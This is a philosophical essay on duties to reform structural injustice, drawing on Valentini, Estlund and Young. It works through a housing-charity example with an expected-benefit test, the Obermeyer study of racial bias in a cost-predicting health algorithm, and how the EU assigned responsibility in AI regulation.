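The philosopher Allen Buchanan defends compulsory contributions to basic health care without claiming that anyone has a moral right to the care. As Hanisch explains in *Universal Health Care and Enforced Beneficence*, Buchanan argues that a single contribution makes almost no difference to a project of that size, so even a generous person has an incentive not to contribute. People also cannot be sure that others will pay. Compulsion solves both problems. Hanisch objects that force is unnecessary if, as Buchanan assumes, everyone is willing to help. In a society where everyone knew this, an information service could tell people where to send their money.

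The objection works only for a society of willing givers. In an ordinary city, where some residents would let others pay, Buchanan's case for compulsion is much stronger. It therefore seems possible to justify taxing non-contributors whether reform is owed as justice or as beneficence. If it is owed as beneficence, however, the council would need to show that the stakes were high, and on Valentini's view it would owe something to taxpayers who had already done their share.

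### Valentini's argument

Many political philosophers treat Rawls's duty as the link between what a just society would look like and what each person should do in an unjust one. Valentini argues that it rarely provides that link. She starts from the claim that principles of distributive justice, which concern people's rights to resources and opportunities, apply first to institutions. No single person can secure those rights for a whole society, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. A state that would probably succeed if it tried does have that duty, and individuals then have derivative duties to create, reform and comply with such institutions. If taxes on the rich are too low, for example, justice requires a rich person to support changing the tax and to bear a fair share of the burden of achieving that change, but not to give money away privately.

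Valentini applies this to three settings:

- Sweden Plus is an imaginary state that secures all its citizens' socioeconomic rights. Citizens only have to obey the law.
- The United Kingdom is legitimate and could do more than it does. Valentini cites an estimate that about 4.6 million people there live in persistent poverty.
- The Global Arena is the world as a whole, where no institution can secure everyone's socioeconomic rights.

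Suppose that 30 per cent of the United Kingdom's population fail to do their share of reform, and that the other 70 per cent could complete it by doing a little more, without an unreasonable burden. Many people would say that justice requires them to do so. Valentini tests this with a university whose rigid contracts stop staff covering for absent colleagues, so that some classes are cancelled and marks arrive late. Seventy per cent of the staff campaign for better contracts and 30 per cent take no interest. The students can complain about the university and the 30 per cent, but they seem to have no complaint against those who have already done their share. If the campaigners make an extra effort, the students should thank them.

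If covering for colleagues were already an accepted part of the job, a lecturer who refused to stand in for someone would fail in a duty owed to the university and its students. Valentini concludes that people owe more than their fair share, as a matter of justice, only if a contract or a role requires it. Citizenship might be such a role in a country with a strong ethos of solidarity, but she suspects that the United Kingdom lacks that ethos.

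Severe poverty is much worse than late marks, and Valentini accepts that higher stakes can create a duty or make it weightier. But a duty of justice is one that somebody else has the standing to demand, and higher stakes do not give anyone that standing. So the 70 per cent may have a very weighty duty to finish the reform, but it is a duty of beneficence.

Valentini then supposes that about 70 per cent of the population will not do their share. John, a shopkeeper, is willing to do his, which would mean delaying the refurbishment of his shop. The reform needs a critical mass of supporters, which he can be virtually certain it will not get. She thinks it would be wasteful and unfair to insist that he pay anyway, so justice requires nothing of him. An awkward consequence is that the more people ignore an injustice, the less justice requires of everyone else.

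Valentini softens this in three ways. John's share lapses only if failure is foreseeable with a high degree of certainty, and in the meantime he should normally show that he is willing to help, because otherwise people may wrongly conclude that nobody is. Those who helped to cause an injustice may have to campaign even without hope of success, to express regret. And John should give more to charity, because he still has the money that reform would have cost him.

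Globally, the duty is weaker still. Valentini imagines that Denmark fails to do its share in building just global institutions, and the United States could make up the difference by doing slightly more than its own. States have no common role that requires them to cover for one another, so the extra effort would be beneficence, and the people it helped should be grateful. If most states refuse to do their share, a small country that sets money aside for the project wastes it.

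Valentini compares this case to a couple trapped in a cave by a boulder. The tourists outside could move it together, but none of them is willing to help, and they all know this. A rescue team eventually frees the couple, who by then have suffered brain damage. She regards the tourists as bad moral agents but denies that any of them broke a duty, because no one could have moved the boulder alone.

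So in most unjust circumstances, the duties expected to come from justice have to come from beneficence. Beneficence leaves people more, but not unlimited, choice about whom to help and how. Where institutional reform is clearly the best way to help, Valentini thinks a person who takes beneficence seriously must support it. The charity could therefore have the same task whether reform is owed as justice or as beneficence.

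### Where one institution can act alone

John's excuse depends on his needing thousands of other people, but each deposit the charity guarantees can get a family into an apartment even if no other organisation joins in. A council with the legal power to limit deposits can do even more, since it can change the rule for every landlord in the city. So neither can say that its effort would be pointless because others will not do their part. Valentini seems to accept this, since she allows that an actor as influential as China or the United States may not be able to claim that its efforts would have little effect.

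Her argument therefore leaves public bodies' duty of justice largely intact. A state that can secure its citizens' socioeconomic rights owes it to them to do so, whether or not it caused their deprivation. A newly elected council that has never made a housing decision would have the same duty as one that had spent decades zoning apartments out of the suburbs.

The charity's capacity to bring about reform does not determine whether it owes reform as justice or as help. In Valentini's example, the United States could succeed alone, but it owes any effort beyond its fair share only as beneficence. What the tenants can demand from the charity therefore depends on the size of its fair share. Valentini deliberately leaves open whether shares should reflect an agent's ability to help, what it gained from the injustice, or how far it contributed to it. If only contribution counts, a non-contributor's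 share is zero and everything it does is help. If ability counts, the charity's share could be considerable, and the tenants could insist on it.

This choice matters more for non-contributors than Valentini's view on making up for other people's failures. Rawls's duty seems to favour counting ability. It applies to everyone regardless of their past and limits the burden each person must bear, which would make little sense if non-contributors never had a share. But it leaves open how large their share should be.

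The boulder example also gives weaker support than it appears to, because it depends on every tourist knowing for certain that the others will refuse. Without that certainty, a tourist could ask the others for help, and Valentini's own requirement to show willingness would normally mean asking. Reformers rarely have such certainty about thousands of strangers. If this is right, shares in reform will lapse less often than the examples suggest, and doubt that a campaign will succeed is not enough to excuse a resident.

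### When reform is likely to fail

Waldron agrees with Valentini that nobody has a natural duty to support a lost cause. Goodin and Barry, by contrast, argue in *Responsibility for Structural Injustice* that people should take a stand against structural injustice even if doing so is likely to be futile. They reject Young's distinction between individual responsibility for past structural injustice and collective responsibility for preventing it in future, and instead extend this third idea of hers, which she developed much less fully. They add that taking such a stand is widely endorsed in social practice.

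The two positions conflict less than they seem to. "Likely to prove futile" is a weaker condition than Valentini's near-certainty, so a resident who thinks a campaign for cheaper housing will probably fail may have to join it on either view. When failure is virtually certain, Valentini expects only people who share responsibility for causing the injustice to take a stand, while Goodin and Barry expect it of non-contributors too.

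How much someone would have to give up to take a stand should matter here. It seems reasonable to expect people to sign a petition or speak at a public meeting for a hopeless cause, since this takes little effort and makes it harder for others to treat the injustice as normal. It seems unreasonable to expect John to give up the money for his shop. Taking a stand is also a poor substitute for reform if an organisation can prevent evictions. A charity that could guarantee deposits but only issued statements would not have done what the tenants need.

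### What makes the situation unjust

The argument so far depends on the assumption that Sandy's situation is unjust, which leaves open Estlund's question of how there can be a wrong without a wrongdoer. On his account, a wrong gives people grounds for resentment, indignation or righteous anger, which he calls grievance attitudes. Someone who stubs a toe on a stone may be angry with the stone, but the stone has not wronged them.

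Estlund argues that a social structure cannot by itself justify attitudes such as resentment, because the same structure could have a natural cause. He imagines a hurricane that destroys a town's police force, so that for several years stronger residents can rob weaker ones with impunity. According to Philip Pettit's theory, the weaker residents are now dominated, because others can interfere in their lives without being held to account. But if nobody was at fault for the damage, they cannot justifiably resent anyone for putting them in this position. So if the same structure wrongs people in other cases, something besides the structure must explain why.

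One possible explanation is that Young overlooked some culprits, since she says little about lawmakers, lobbyists and voters, or about earlier generations. Estlund gives the example of a builder who ignores safety rules. If the building collapses many years later and kills people, the builder has still wronged them. Sandy's housing shortage could likewise result from old wrongs, including negligence and failures to act.

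Estlund points out that inaction by people who ought to end the shortage cannot explain why it was unjust to begin with, because when a duty to remedy something first arises, nobody has yet broken it. He calls this the "unjust already" problem. Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, raises a related difficulty for McKeown, whose work he finds much clearer about what is structural than about what is unjust.

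Stephanie Collins, in *Rage Against the Machine*, defends resentment towards structures. In her view, a structure is made up of people in related roles, as a machine is made up of parts, and it can outlast any of them. Unlike a hurricane, a structure depends on people's choices to keep going, even when those people have few alternatives and are not to blame. Anger at the structure can therefore make sense, because the people in it can hear the anger and begin to act differently. Estlund was not persuaded that purely structural wrongs exist. In a later talk, *Is Purely Structural Wrong an Illusion?* (2025), he suggests that such structures seem wrong because they look like the results of somebody's favouritism, much as a person can feel in danger on a ledge they know is safe.

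Collins's reply helps explain why people resent structures, but it does not clearly show that a structure has wronged them. Anger can lead people to change their behaviour, which is a good reason to express it, but having a reason to express anger is not the same as having a grievance. Estlund's doubt on this point seems reasonable.

The doubt has limited consequences for reform. Estlund says that people can have obligations to help the victims of natural disasters, so the charity could have a duty of beneficence even if nobody had wronged Sandy. The city government would still have a duty of justice on Valentini's account, because a capable state owes its members adequate resources and she does not make this depend on how they came to lack them. Sandy could demand help from the state, just as a family that lost its home in a hurricane could.

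## How a reform is justified by its expected effect

The charity in Sandy's city offers tenants deposit guarantees because it predicts that fewer families will be homeless with the guarantees than without them. This is its reason whether it owes tenants the guarantees as justice or as help. The charity also has to show that the improvement is worth the cost, and that it is reasonable to ask the people who pay for the guarantees to do so.

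### The comparison a reformer makes

The comparison needs five quantities:

- D₀ is the disadvantage expected at the baseline, which is the future without the reform.
- D₁ is the disadvantage expected if the reform works.
- p is the chance that the reform works.
- C is the cost of the reform, in the same unit as the disadvantage.
- w is a weight for who bears the cost. It is 1 if they can easily afford it, and higher if they are badly off themselves.

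The reform passes the test if the expected reduction in disadvantage is greater than the weighted cost:

p × (D₀ − D₁) > w × C

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 200 families in the city will become homeless next year because they cannot pay a deposit, and that they will stay homeless for five months on average. The baseline is then 1,000 family-months of homelessness. If landlords accept the charity's guarantees, only 80 families will become homeless, which makes 400 family-months. The charity thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that landlords will accept. The expected reduction is 0.7 × (1,000 − 400), or 420 family-months.

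The scheme costs $600,000. If a temporary apartment costs $2,000 a month, that money could instead prevent 300 family-months of homelessness. The charity's donors can easily afford the cost, so w is 1, and the guarantees pass the test because 420 is more than 300. If the charity recovered the money through a fee on low-income tenants and set w at 1.5, the weighted cost would be 450 and the scheme would fail, although it would house just as many families.

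A reform can also do harm if it fails. Landlords who know that a charity backs their tenants might ask for larger deposits from everyone, which could raise homelessness to 1,100 family-months. If there is a 30 per cent chance of this, the expected reduction falls from 420 to 390 family-months, which is still enough to justify the reform.

The baseline is a forecast, not the current level of disadvantage. If the council is about to limit deposits to one month's rent, homelessness might fall to 500 family-months even without the guarantees. The guarantees would then prevent an expected 70 family-months, too few to justify their cost. A reform justified this way therefore loses its justification when the disadvantage goes away, which partly answers the objection that such justifications have no stopping point.

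None of the five quantities reflects who caused the housing shortage, so the argument can apply to those who did not contribute to it. But the calculation shows only that the reform is worth carrying out, not that the charity must carry it out.

### Why reformers still need history

Reforms are compared only by their expected effects, but the past is often the best evidence for what those effects will be. Susan Erck (2023), in *Taking responsibility responsibly*, distinguishes two ways of explaining an injustice. A narrative explanation identifies the agents who brought it about, and judgements of blame depend on it. An etiological explanation identifies the causes operating now, so that a reformer can see where to intervene. Erck argues that it is misleading to treat forward-looking responsibility as less dependent on causal knowledge, as philosophers sometimes do, because nobody can say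 what an agent should do about a problem without some idea of what keeps it going. Young also thought that reformers must look back to understand how a structure works, not to find a culprit.

A reform can fail the test if it rests on a wrong diagnosis. The example of Sandy's city assumes that families become homeless because they lack savings. But suppose that old zoning decisions still keep the number of apartments below the number of families who need one. A guarantee would then mostly change which families get the existing apartments, so D₁ would be close to D₀ and the scheme would fail the test however many guarantees the charity issued. Someone who knew the history of the zoning rules would be more likely to notice the shortage and its cause.

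Erck criticises philosophers, including Miller, who suppose that the remedy for large-scale deprivation is easy to see and that the hard part is deciding who should provide it. She argues that people who take on responsibility for an injustice should give reasonable thought to rival explanations of it and have reasons for preferring one. This seems right, though it demands a lot of a small charity. The charity needs to settle only the disputes about causes that would change what it does.

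History can also support a claim about who should pay, for example that a developer who profited from the shortage should finance the guarantees. Who pays does not change how many families the guarantees would house.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of health

A well-known study of American health care illustrates this reasoning. Many US health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to predict which patients need them most. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such software to about 200 million people a year.

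*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools. The researchers had the software's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later medical records, access that outsiders seldom get to commercial algorithms. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, but not their race, to produce a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

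Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, so the score did not measure need equally well for both groups. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. At the same scores, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The cause was that the software's makers had trained it to predict a patient's medical spending in the following year as a stand-in for health needs. It predicted spending well for both groups. Among the 5 per cent of patients with the highest scores, spending averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year lower than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The software therefore scored Black patients as healthier than they were, and predicting cost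 more accurately made it underestimate their needs more.

Obermeyer and colleagues list several possible reasons for the difference in spending, including difficulty getting to appointments, competing demands from work and children, distrust of doctors and the way doctors treat Black patients. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up significantly more preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. Many people trace the distrust to the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Himmelreich and Lim doubt that the study directly explains the distrust, because too few Black Americans know about it. But nobody had to resolve this disagreement to improve the software, because it was enough to know that spending understates Black patients' needs. Someone who wanted to close the spending gap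 itself would have to know why it exists.

### What the percentages measure

In the study, Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of all patients above the 97th percentile, the group that the hospital automatically identified for the programme. To estimate what this share would be without the bias, the researchers ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients then rose to 46.5 per cent.

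Later summaries often misreport these figures. Himmelreich and Lim write that more than 46 per cent of Black patients should have received help and only 17.7 per cent did. These cannot be shares of all Black patients, because only about 3 per cent of all patients score above the 97th percentile. A rough calculation from the sample size suggests that the simulation would raise the share of Black patients who are in the top group from about 4 per cent to about 12 per cent. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* attributes the increase to replacing the cost measure, but the simulation only swapped patients and did not change what the software predicted.

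In a separate experiment on changing the target, the researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of their data, each to predict a different outcome, and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the model predicted | Black patients' share of the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
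|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, from 14.1 per cent. That starting figure differs from the commercial software's 17.7 per cent because it comes from the researchers' own model. The patients selected by predicted illness accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending, so the change would be less useful to a hospital that mainly wanted to save money.

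Relying on doctors to correct the scores would have achieved much less. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each score level, keeping the actual enrolment rate for that level, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent. If it had enrolled the same number of patients but chosen those with the worst predicted health, the figure would have been 29.2 per cent.

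The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. This percentage measures the change in how far the scores understated Black patients' illness, not how many more patients received care or became healthier.

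The 48,772 excess conditions correspond to D₀ and the 7,758 to D₁. The reform took little extra work, because the new version used the same data and training process. The researchers did not need to show that anyone was at fault, and they describe the choice to predict cost as reasonable on its face, since it was standard in the industry. They had contributed almost nothing to the disadvantage. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished their analysis, and then worked with it unpaid.

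Selecting sicker patients reduces disadvantage only if the programme helps them, so the justification partly depends on an assumption that the study did not test. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. This is plausible, but a patient can be too ill for extra appointments to make much difference.

### What has happened to such tools since 2019

After the findings, New York regulators wrote to the insurer UnitedHealth, telling it to show that its Impact Pro software was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. They called the results unacceptable "whether intentional or not". In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) reported that they had found biased algorithms throughout the health care system while working with dozens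 of health care providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators.

Methods for finding a bad prediction target have improved. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a measure called AEquity, which its developers tested on the choice between predicting cost and predicting health. Records from only 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of the available data, with equal numbers of Black and white patients, were enough to identify the target that produced the least bias.

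Hospitals now check their software more often too. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) surveyed American hospitals and found that 71 per cent used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66 per cent a year earlier. Of those, 74 per cent had checked at least some of their models for bias, and the share that had checked all or most of them rose from 44 to 57 per cent in a year. Only about half of the hospitals answered the survey. A check can also miss bias if it uses the wrong outcome. A hospital that compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found nothing wrong with the software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

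A 2024 federal nondiscrimination rule covers the tools that health care providers use to support decisions about patients. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* that these include paper flowcharts as well as software. A court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in 2025, but the US health department's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that the rest remains in force.

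Under a separate requirement that is ending, developers of certified health software had to supply a "model card" with detailed information about each predictive tool. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the card to a nutrition label. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule from the federal office for health information technology, removes a range of such requirements, most of them starting in late December. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the model card requirement is among them. Without the cards, hospitals may find it harder to learn what a developer trained a tool to predict.

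### Uncertain forecasts

The end of the model cards also shows how quickly a baseline can change. In 2025, a reformer could reasonably have assumed that every hospital would soon have this information, but that forecast is already out of date. Hospitals' use of the tools is changing just as fast. Chang and colleagues found that among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36 to 61 per cent in one year.

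Their survey also shows why it is hard to forecast how the benefits of AI will be distributed. In 2024, 81 per cent of urban hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 56 per cent of rural ones. The gap was even wider between hospitals that belong to a larger system, at 86 per cent, and independent hospitals, at 37 per cent. But the survey measured use, not benefit, so it does not establish that rural patients are losing out or that someone should pay for their hospitals to catch up. Rural patients are missing something if the tools improve care, but some may be better off without them if many of the tools are biased in the way that the cost-based software was.

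The baseline is uncertain as well. The gap between urban and rural hospitals shrank from 29 to 25 percentage points in a year. At that pace, it would close in about six years without any reform. But two surveys are weak evidence of a trend, and the gap between independent hospitals and the others hardly changed.

This uncertainty is a serious problem for the argument, but it does not favour doing nothing, which also relies on a forecast, namely that the baseline will be tolerable. Reformers often do not need a precise forecast. In the invented example, the guarantees prevent 600 family-months of homelessness if they work and cost the equivalent of 300 family-months, so they pass the test whenever the chance of success is above 50 per cent, and the charity does not need to know whether it is 60 or 80.

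Reformers can also reduce the uncertainty by testing a reform before committing to it. The charity could guarantee fifty deposits and see how landlords react. Obermeyer and colleagues were able to test a new target on existing records before anyone used it on patients, which is one reason their case is convincing. Many reforms cannot be tested like this, because their effects depend on how thousands of people respond.

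When nobody can even roughly estimate the chance of success, the comparison is inconclusive. It then seems sensible to prefer reforms that would help under several forecasts. For example, paying rural hospitals to buy predictive tools is a good idea only if the tools are good, but paying for staff who can check the tools would be useful either way, since they could identify the good ones and reject the biased ones. Rural hospitals are also less likely than urban ones to evaluate the tools they have.

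### Whether a reform makes anyone better off

The British philosopher Derek Parfit raised a stranger difficulty, the non-identity problem, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. If our parents had conceived a few months earlier or later, they would have had a different child. Large reforms affect where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. If Sandy's city built thousands of apartments near the mall, after several generations hardly anyone living there would have existed if the apartments had not been built.

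Suppose the city does not build the apartments, and a tenant born there a century from now ends up in the same trouble as Sandy. It seems she cannot say the city's inaction made her worse off, because she would never have been born if the city had built them, and her life is presumably still worth living. Likewise, if the city does build them, no tenant a century later can say that the reform improved her life. So it is unclear whose disadvantage the reform prevents.

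The problem hardly arises for many reforms. A deposit guarantee helps families who are already looking for an apartment, and a new prediction target changes which living patients get extra care next year. The problem matters for reforms that take decades to have their main effects, as changes to zoning often do.

Parfit held that we can compare outcomes even when nobody is better off in one than in the other. If the same number of people would exist in both, the worse outcome is the one whose people have worse lives. The comparison of D₀ with D₁ is of this kind, because the two totals can count different families. But Parfit's principle covers only populations of equal size, and he did not find a satisfactory one for other cases. A reform that led to fewer births might lower total homelessness without improving anybody's prospects. Counting the share of families who become homeless would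 avoid this, although the share can fall while the number of homeless families rises if the population grows.

Another reply suits structural disadvantage in particular. The future tenant can complain that the housing rules give people in her position much worse prospects than others alive at the same time, and that nobody can justify this to her. Her complaint compares two positions in one society, so it does not matter that she would not exist in a reformed one. But the city could also remove her complaint by making everyone's prospects equally bad, so this reply works best together with Parfit's principle.

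Arguments based on past wrongs face the same difficulty. Most people whose ancestors suffered a great injustice several generations ago would not exist if it had never happened, so it is hard to say that the injustice made them worse off than they would have been. An argument from future effects avoids this difficulty when the people the reform would help are already alive.

### Good totals and unfair burdens

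A reform can pass the test and still treat some people unfairly. Himmelreich and Lim illustrate this with an example from Scanlon. Jones has had an accident in the transmission room of a television station and is in terrible pain. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a football broadcast. If enough people are watching, their combined pleasure might outweigh an hour of his pain, but most of us think the station should rescue him anyway.

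Himmelreich and Lim argue against governing AI only by weighing harms and benefits, because that requires a controversial theory of how to add them up. The same objection applies to their own suggestion that we ask which changes will reduce future disadvantage, since almost any answer involves adding up effects on different people. They could reply that a theory of justice decides which disadvantages count, but that theory would also have to limit what a reformer may impose on a few people for the sake of many.

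The weight w only partly achieves this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the council could prevent 420 family-months of homelessness by clearing a caravan site to build apartments. The ten families on the site would each be homeless for a year, a total of 120 family-months. Even if the council tripled the weight of their losses, the total would be 360 and the plan would pass. But each of these families would lose its home for twelve months to spare other families about five months each, so each has a stronger complaint against the plan than any single family that would suffer without it.

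The council could meet the complaint by finding the ten families temporary apartments before it cleared the site. At $2,000 a month per family, a year's rent would cost $240,000, the equivalent of 120 family-months, and the plan would still pass easily. A reform with a large enough total benefit can often cover the cost of protecting the people it would otherwise hurt. When it can, the total benefit is a poor excuse for leaving them unprotected.

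Rawls's difference principle is a stricter test. It requires inequalities in income, wealth and similar goods to work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. A scheme that improved the total but left the poorest tenants worse off than a workable alternative would fail. Rawls also thought that people who live under major institutions should be able to know and accept the reasons for them. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) applies Rawls's principles to AI systems that help decide who gets welfare, credit or bail. He infers that those who develop and deploy such systems should test them beforehand and explain their performance in non-technical terms.

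The health care software is a more difficult case because the programme has a limited number of places. When a sicker Black patient gains a place, a healthier white patient loses one. This is a real loss to someone who did nothing wrong. But the healthier patient would have had the place only because the software underestimated how ill other people were, and a sicker person has a stronger claim to a programme designed for people with complex needs. A hospital could openly give the healthier patient this reason.

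## How the work is divided when no one is at fault

A reform can be worthwhile without being anyone's responsibility. When someone is at fault, this is rarely a problem, because whoever did the harm has to repair it. When no one is at fault, or the people able to act did not contribute to the disadvantage, reformers need another basis for dividing the work.

### Young's four parameters

Young proposes four considerations, which she calls parameters of reasoning, to help people decide which injustices to work on and what to do about them:

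- Power is the influence an agent has over the process. Large clothing retailers such as Gap and Benetton contract directly with small manufacturers, so it makes sense to expect more of their senior managers than of a shopper.
- Privilege is what an agent gains from the structure. People who gain from it can usually change their habits at little cost. A well-off shopper can pay more for a shirt, while a shopper on a low wage may have to go without one.
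- Interest is an agent's stake in change. The garment workers have the greatest stake.
- Collective ability is access to organisations that already exist, such as unions, church groups or student societies.

Young's example of collective ability is the student campaign against sweatshops in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Student groups concentrated on their universities, which buy clothing in bulk and have more influence than individual consumers, and they used existing campus organisations to spread the message. Young credits their success to communication and persuasion. Marin thinks this explanation is incomplete, since people also listened to the students because they saw college students as respectable and knowledgeable. A seamstress who made the same case might have had less effect.

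Young wrote the parameters for people who contribute to an injustice, but non-contributors can use them too. The parameters are hard to apply because they often pick out different people. The companies with the most power over the clothing industry usually have an interest in keeping it as it is, while the workers have a strong interest in change but little power. Young responds that people with some influence over the powerful should pressure them, as the students did.

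Power and privilege also don't always go together. A retired homeowner in Sandy's city may own a house that has doubled in value because of the shortage, but have no say over zoning. A planner who rents a small apartment may have a lot of influence over zoning despite having gained nothing from the shortage. Marin makes a similar point against the political theorist Alasia Nuti, who holds the privileged responsible because they receive unjust benefits. Receiving a benefit does not by itself make anyone more able to change the structure.

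Young does not rank the parameters, so they cannot be used to rank people by how much they must do. But the parameters conflict much less if reformers use each one for a different decision. Power is a good guide to who should change the rules, privilege to who should pay, interest to who should say what needs changing, and collective ability to how people should organise. The planner could then draft new zoning rules, and the homeowner could pay a little more tax.

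### Principles borrowed from the climate debate

Young's parameters leave out some ideas that many people associate with fairness, such as equal shares. Philosophers and negotiators debating who should cut greenhouse gas emissions rely mainly on five principles: effectiveness, ability, equality, need and desert. Some philosophers have applied the same five to AI, asking how individuals, companies and governments should share responsibility for steering its development in a desirable direction.

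Dividing the work effectively means giving it to whoever will do it best, usually those with the most ability, including knowledge, money and political influence. For AI, this gives most of the work to large companies, rich governments and international organisations. But people will not cooperate with a division they think is grossly unfair, so one that looks effective may still fail.

Dividing responsibility equally can mean giving everyone the same share, which is impossible while people differ so much in knowledge and money. It can also mean dividing it in whatever way will spread the benefits and risks of AI most equally. Capable agents would then do more of the work, but members of underrepresented groups would also need a part in it, because they will notice risks that others miss.

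For AI, need means vulnerability to its effects. In the climate debate, people usually treat need as a reason to ask less of someone, so that poor countries pay less for cutting emissions. This works less well for AI, because people who are excused from responsibility may also lose their say in decisions.

Desert can still apply where nobody is at fault, if what counts is creating a risk rather than causing a harm. The people who build AI systems would then have more responsibility than others, even if their systems have not yet hurt anyone.

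The philosophers who apply these principles to AI also argue that anyone given responsibility must be given influence. For example, an association's members would be unfair and irrational to make its board responsible for the finances but forbid it to make financial decisions. The philosophers infer that giving vulnerable groups more responsibility is a way to empower them.

The example shows that the members ought to give the board control of the money, but not that they will, so it supports the first claim better than the inference. A patient group that accepts responsibility for finding bias in hospital software, but never sees the software's predictions, takes on a burden without gaining influence. People can also have influence without responsibility, as when a council lets tenants vote on its housing plan without giving them a duty to attend the meetings. It therefore seems safer to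 give vulnerable people influence first, and to ask them to take on responsibility once they can use that influence.

Ability matters under all five principles, because nobody can have a responsibility to do something they cannot do. But if fairness requires that people from underrepresented groups help to guide AI, and they lack the necessary knowledge, then others have a responsibility to help them acquire it. Expertise in ethics or political science may be as useful for guiding AI as technical knowledge.

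These philosophers also consider reversing the familiar rule, so that anyone who can help ought to help. They reject this as a general rule, since being able to build something is no reason to build it, but find it reasonable where people already agree that a task should be done and the burden on each person is not too great. This limited version is very close to the premise missing from the argument for the charity in Sandy's city. But it depends on agreement about the goal, and people disagree about which direction for AI is desirable.

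### How the European Union divided the work

When the European Union prepared its rules for AI, it had to decide both what the goal was and who would do which part of the work. The European Parliament called for action in 2016. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, appointed an expert group in 2018, published a policy paper in 2020 and proposed a regulation in April 2021. *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation* examines the documents from these years and compares three grounds for assigning someone a task: having contributed to the problem, benefiting from the technology, and being able to act.

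The Commission divided the work mainly by who was in a position to do it. Its 2020 paper recommended giving each obligation to whoever is "best placed" to address the risk, and named developers as best placed during development. The 2021 proposal also required companies that put high-risk systems on the market to keep monitoring them after sale. Neither document makes these obligations depend on proof that a company has done anything wrong.

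The expert group also recommended "ethics by design", which means building ethical norms into AI systems. Designers have the skills to do this, but that does not settle which norms they should choose. The article argues that this arrangement may increase designers' influence at the public's expense. It cites a global survey in which 91.7 per cent of software developers were men, and notes that a few large companies dominate the market. Giving tasks to those best placed to do them can therefore give more power to people who already have it. The article suggests discussing the values involved in public and cultivating a sense of responsibility among the people who do the work.

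Who is best placed to prevent harm also depends on which risks the rules cover. The expert group's 2018 draft guidelines mentioned possible long-term dangers from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability across most tasks. The final 2019 version played these down, and the 2021 proposal did not discuss them, so nobody was given the task of preventing them. The article suggests that politicians prefer problems they can deal with during their term, and that the AI industry, which was well represented, preferred to discuss its current products. However, the law that the EU adopted in 2024 includes duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

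The article's broadest conclusion is that competition was the primary value throughout, and that ethics was a way to win it. The Commission wrote in 2017 that no measure should "stifle innovation", and later described ethical AI as an area where Europe could lead the world. But safety and ethics also have a high priority in the documents, and any duty to prevent harm needs some limit on how much it requires. So the evidence may show only that the Commission chose this limit with companies' competitiveness in mind. That would still be a fair criticism, because the people at risk from a system might have chosen a different limit.

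### Social roles and support for activists

Laws like this give tasks to organisations, while the philosopher Robin Zheng's (2018) role-ideal model describes what individuals should do. People take part in structures through their social roles, such as parent, colleague, employer or neighbour, and structures persist because people perform these roles as expected. Each person is therefore responsible for performing their roles according to an ideal of what those roles should be, which often means pushing against their usual limits. A letting agent in Sandy's city could tell landlords that a steady wage is better evidence of a good tenant than three months' rent in savings.

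This gives people something definite to do without having to leave their jobs or join a movement. It also partly answers a complaint by some supporters of effective altruism, which tries to find the most effective ways of helping others. They say that concern with structural injustice gives individuals no concrete way to act.

Young has doubts about relying on the tasks institutions already assign. A clothing retailer may employ a spokeswoman who issues statements of concern about sweatshops, a lawyer who checks that its contracts are legal everywhere and a sales clerk who flatters the customers. The injustice continues partly because they all do their jobs well. Zheng can reply that an ideal may conflict with a job description. But a lawyer who pushes too hard may be fired, and some necessary work belongs to no existing role. For example, Young observes that it is nobody's job to protect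 workers who try to form a union in a hidden factory.

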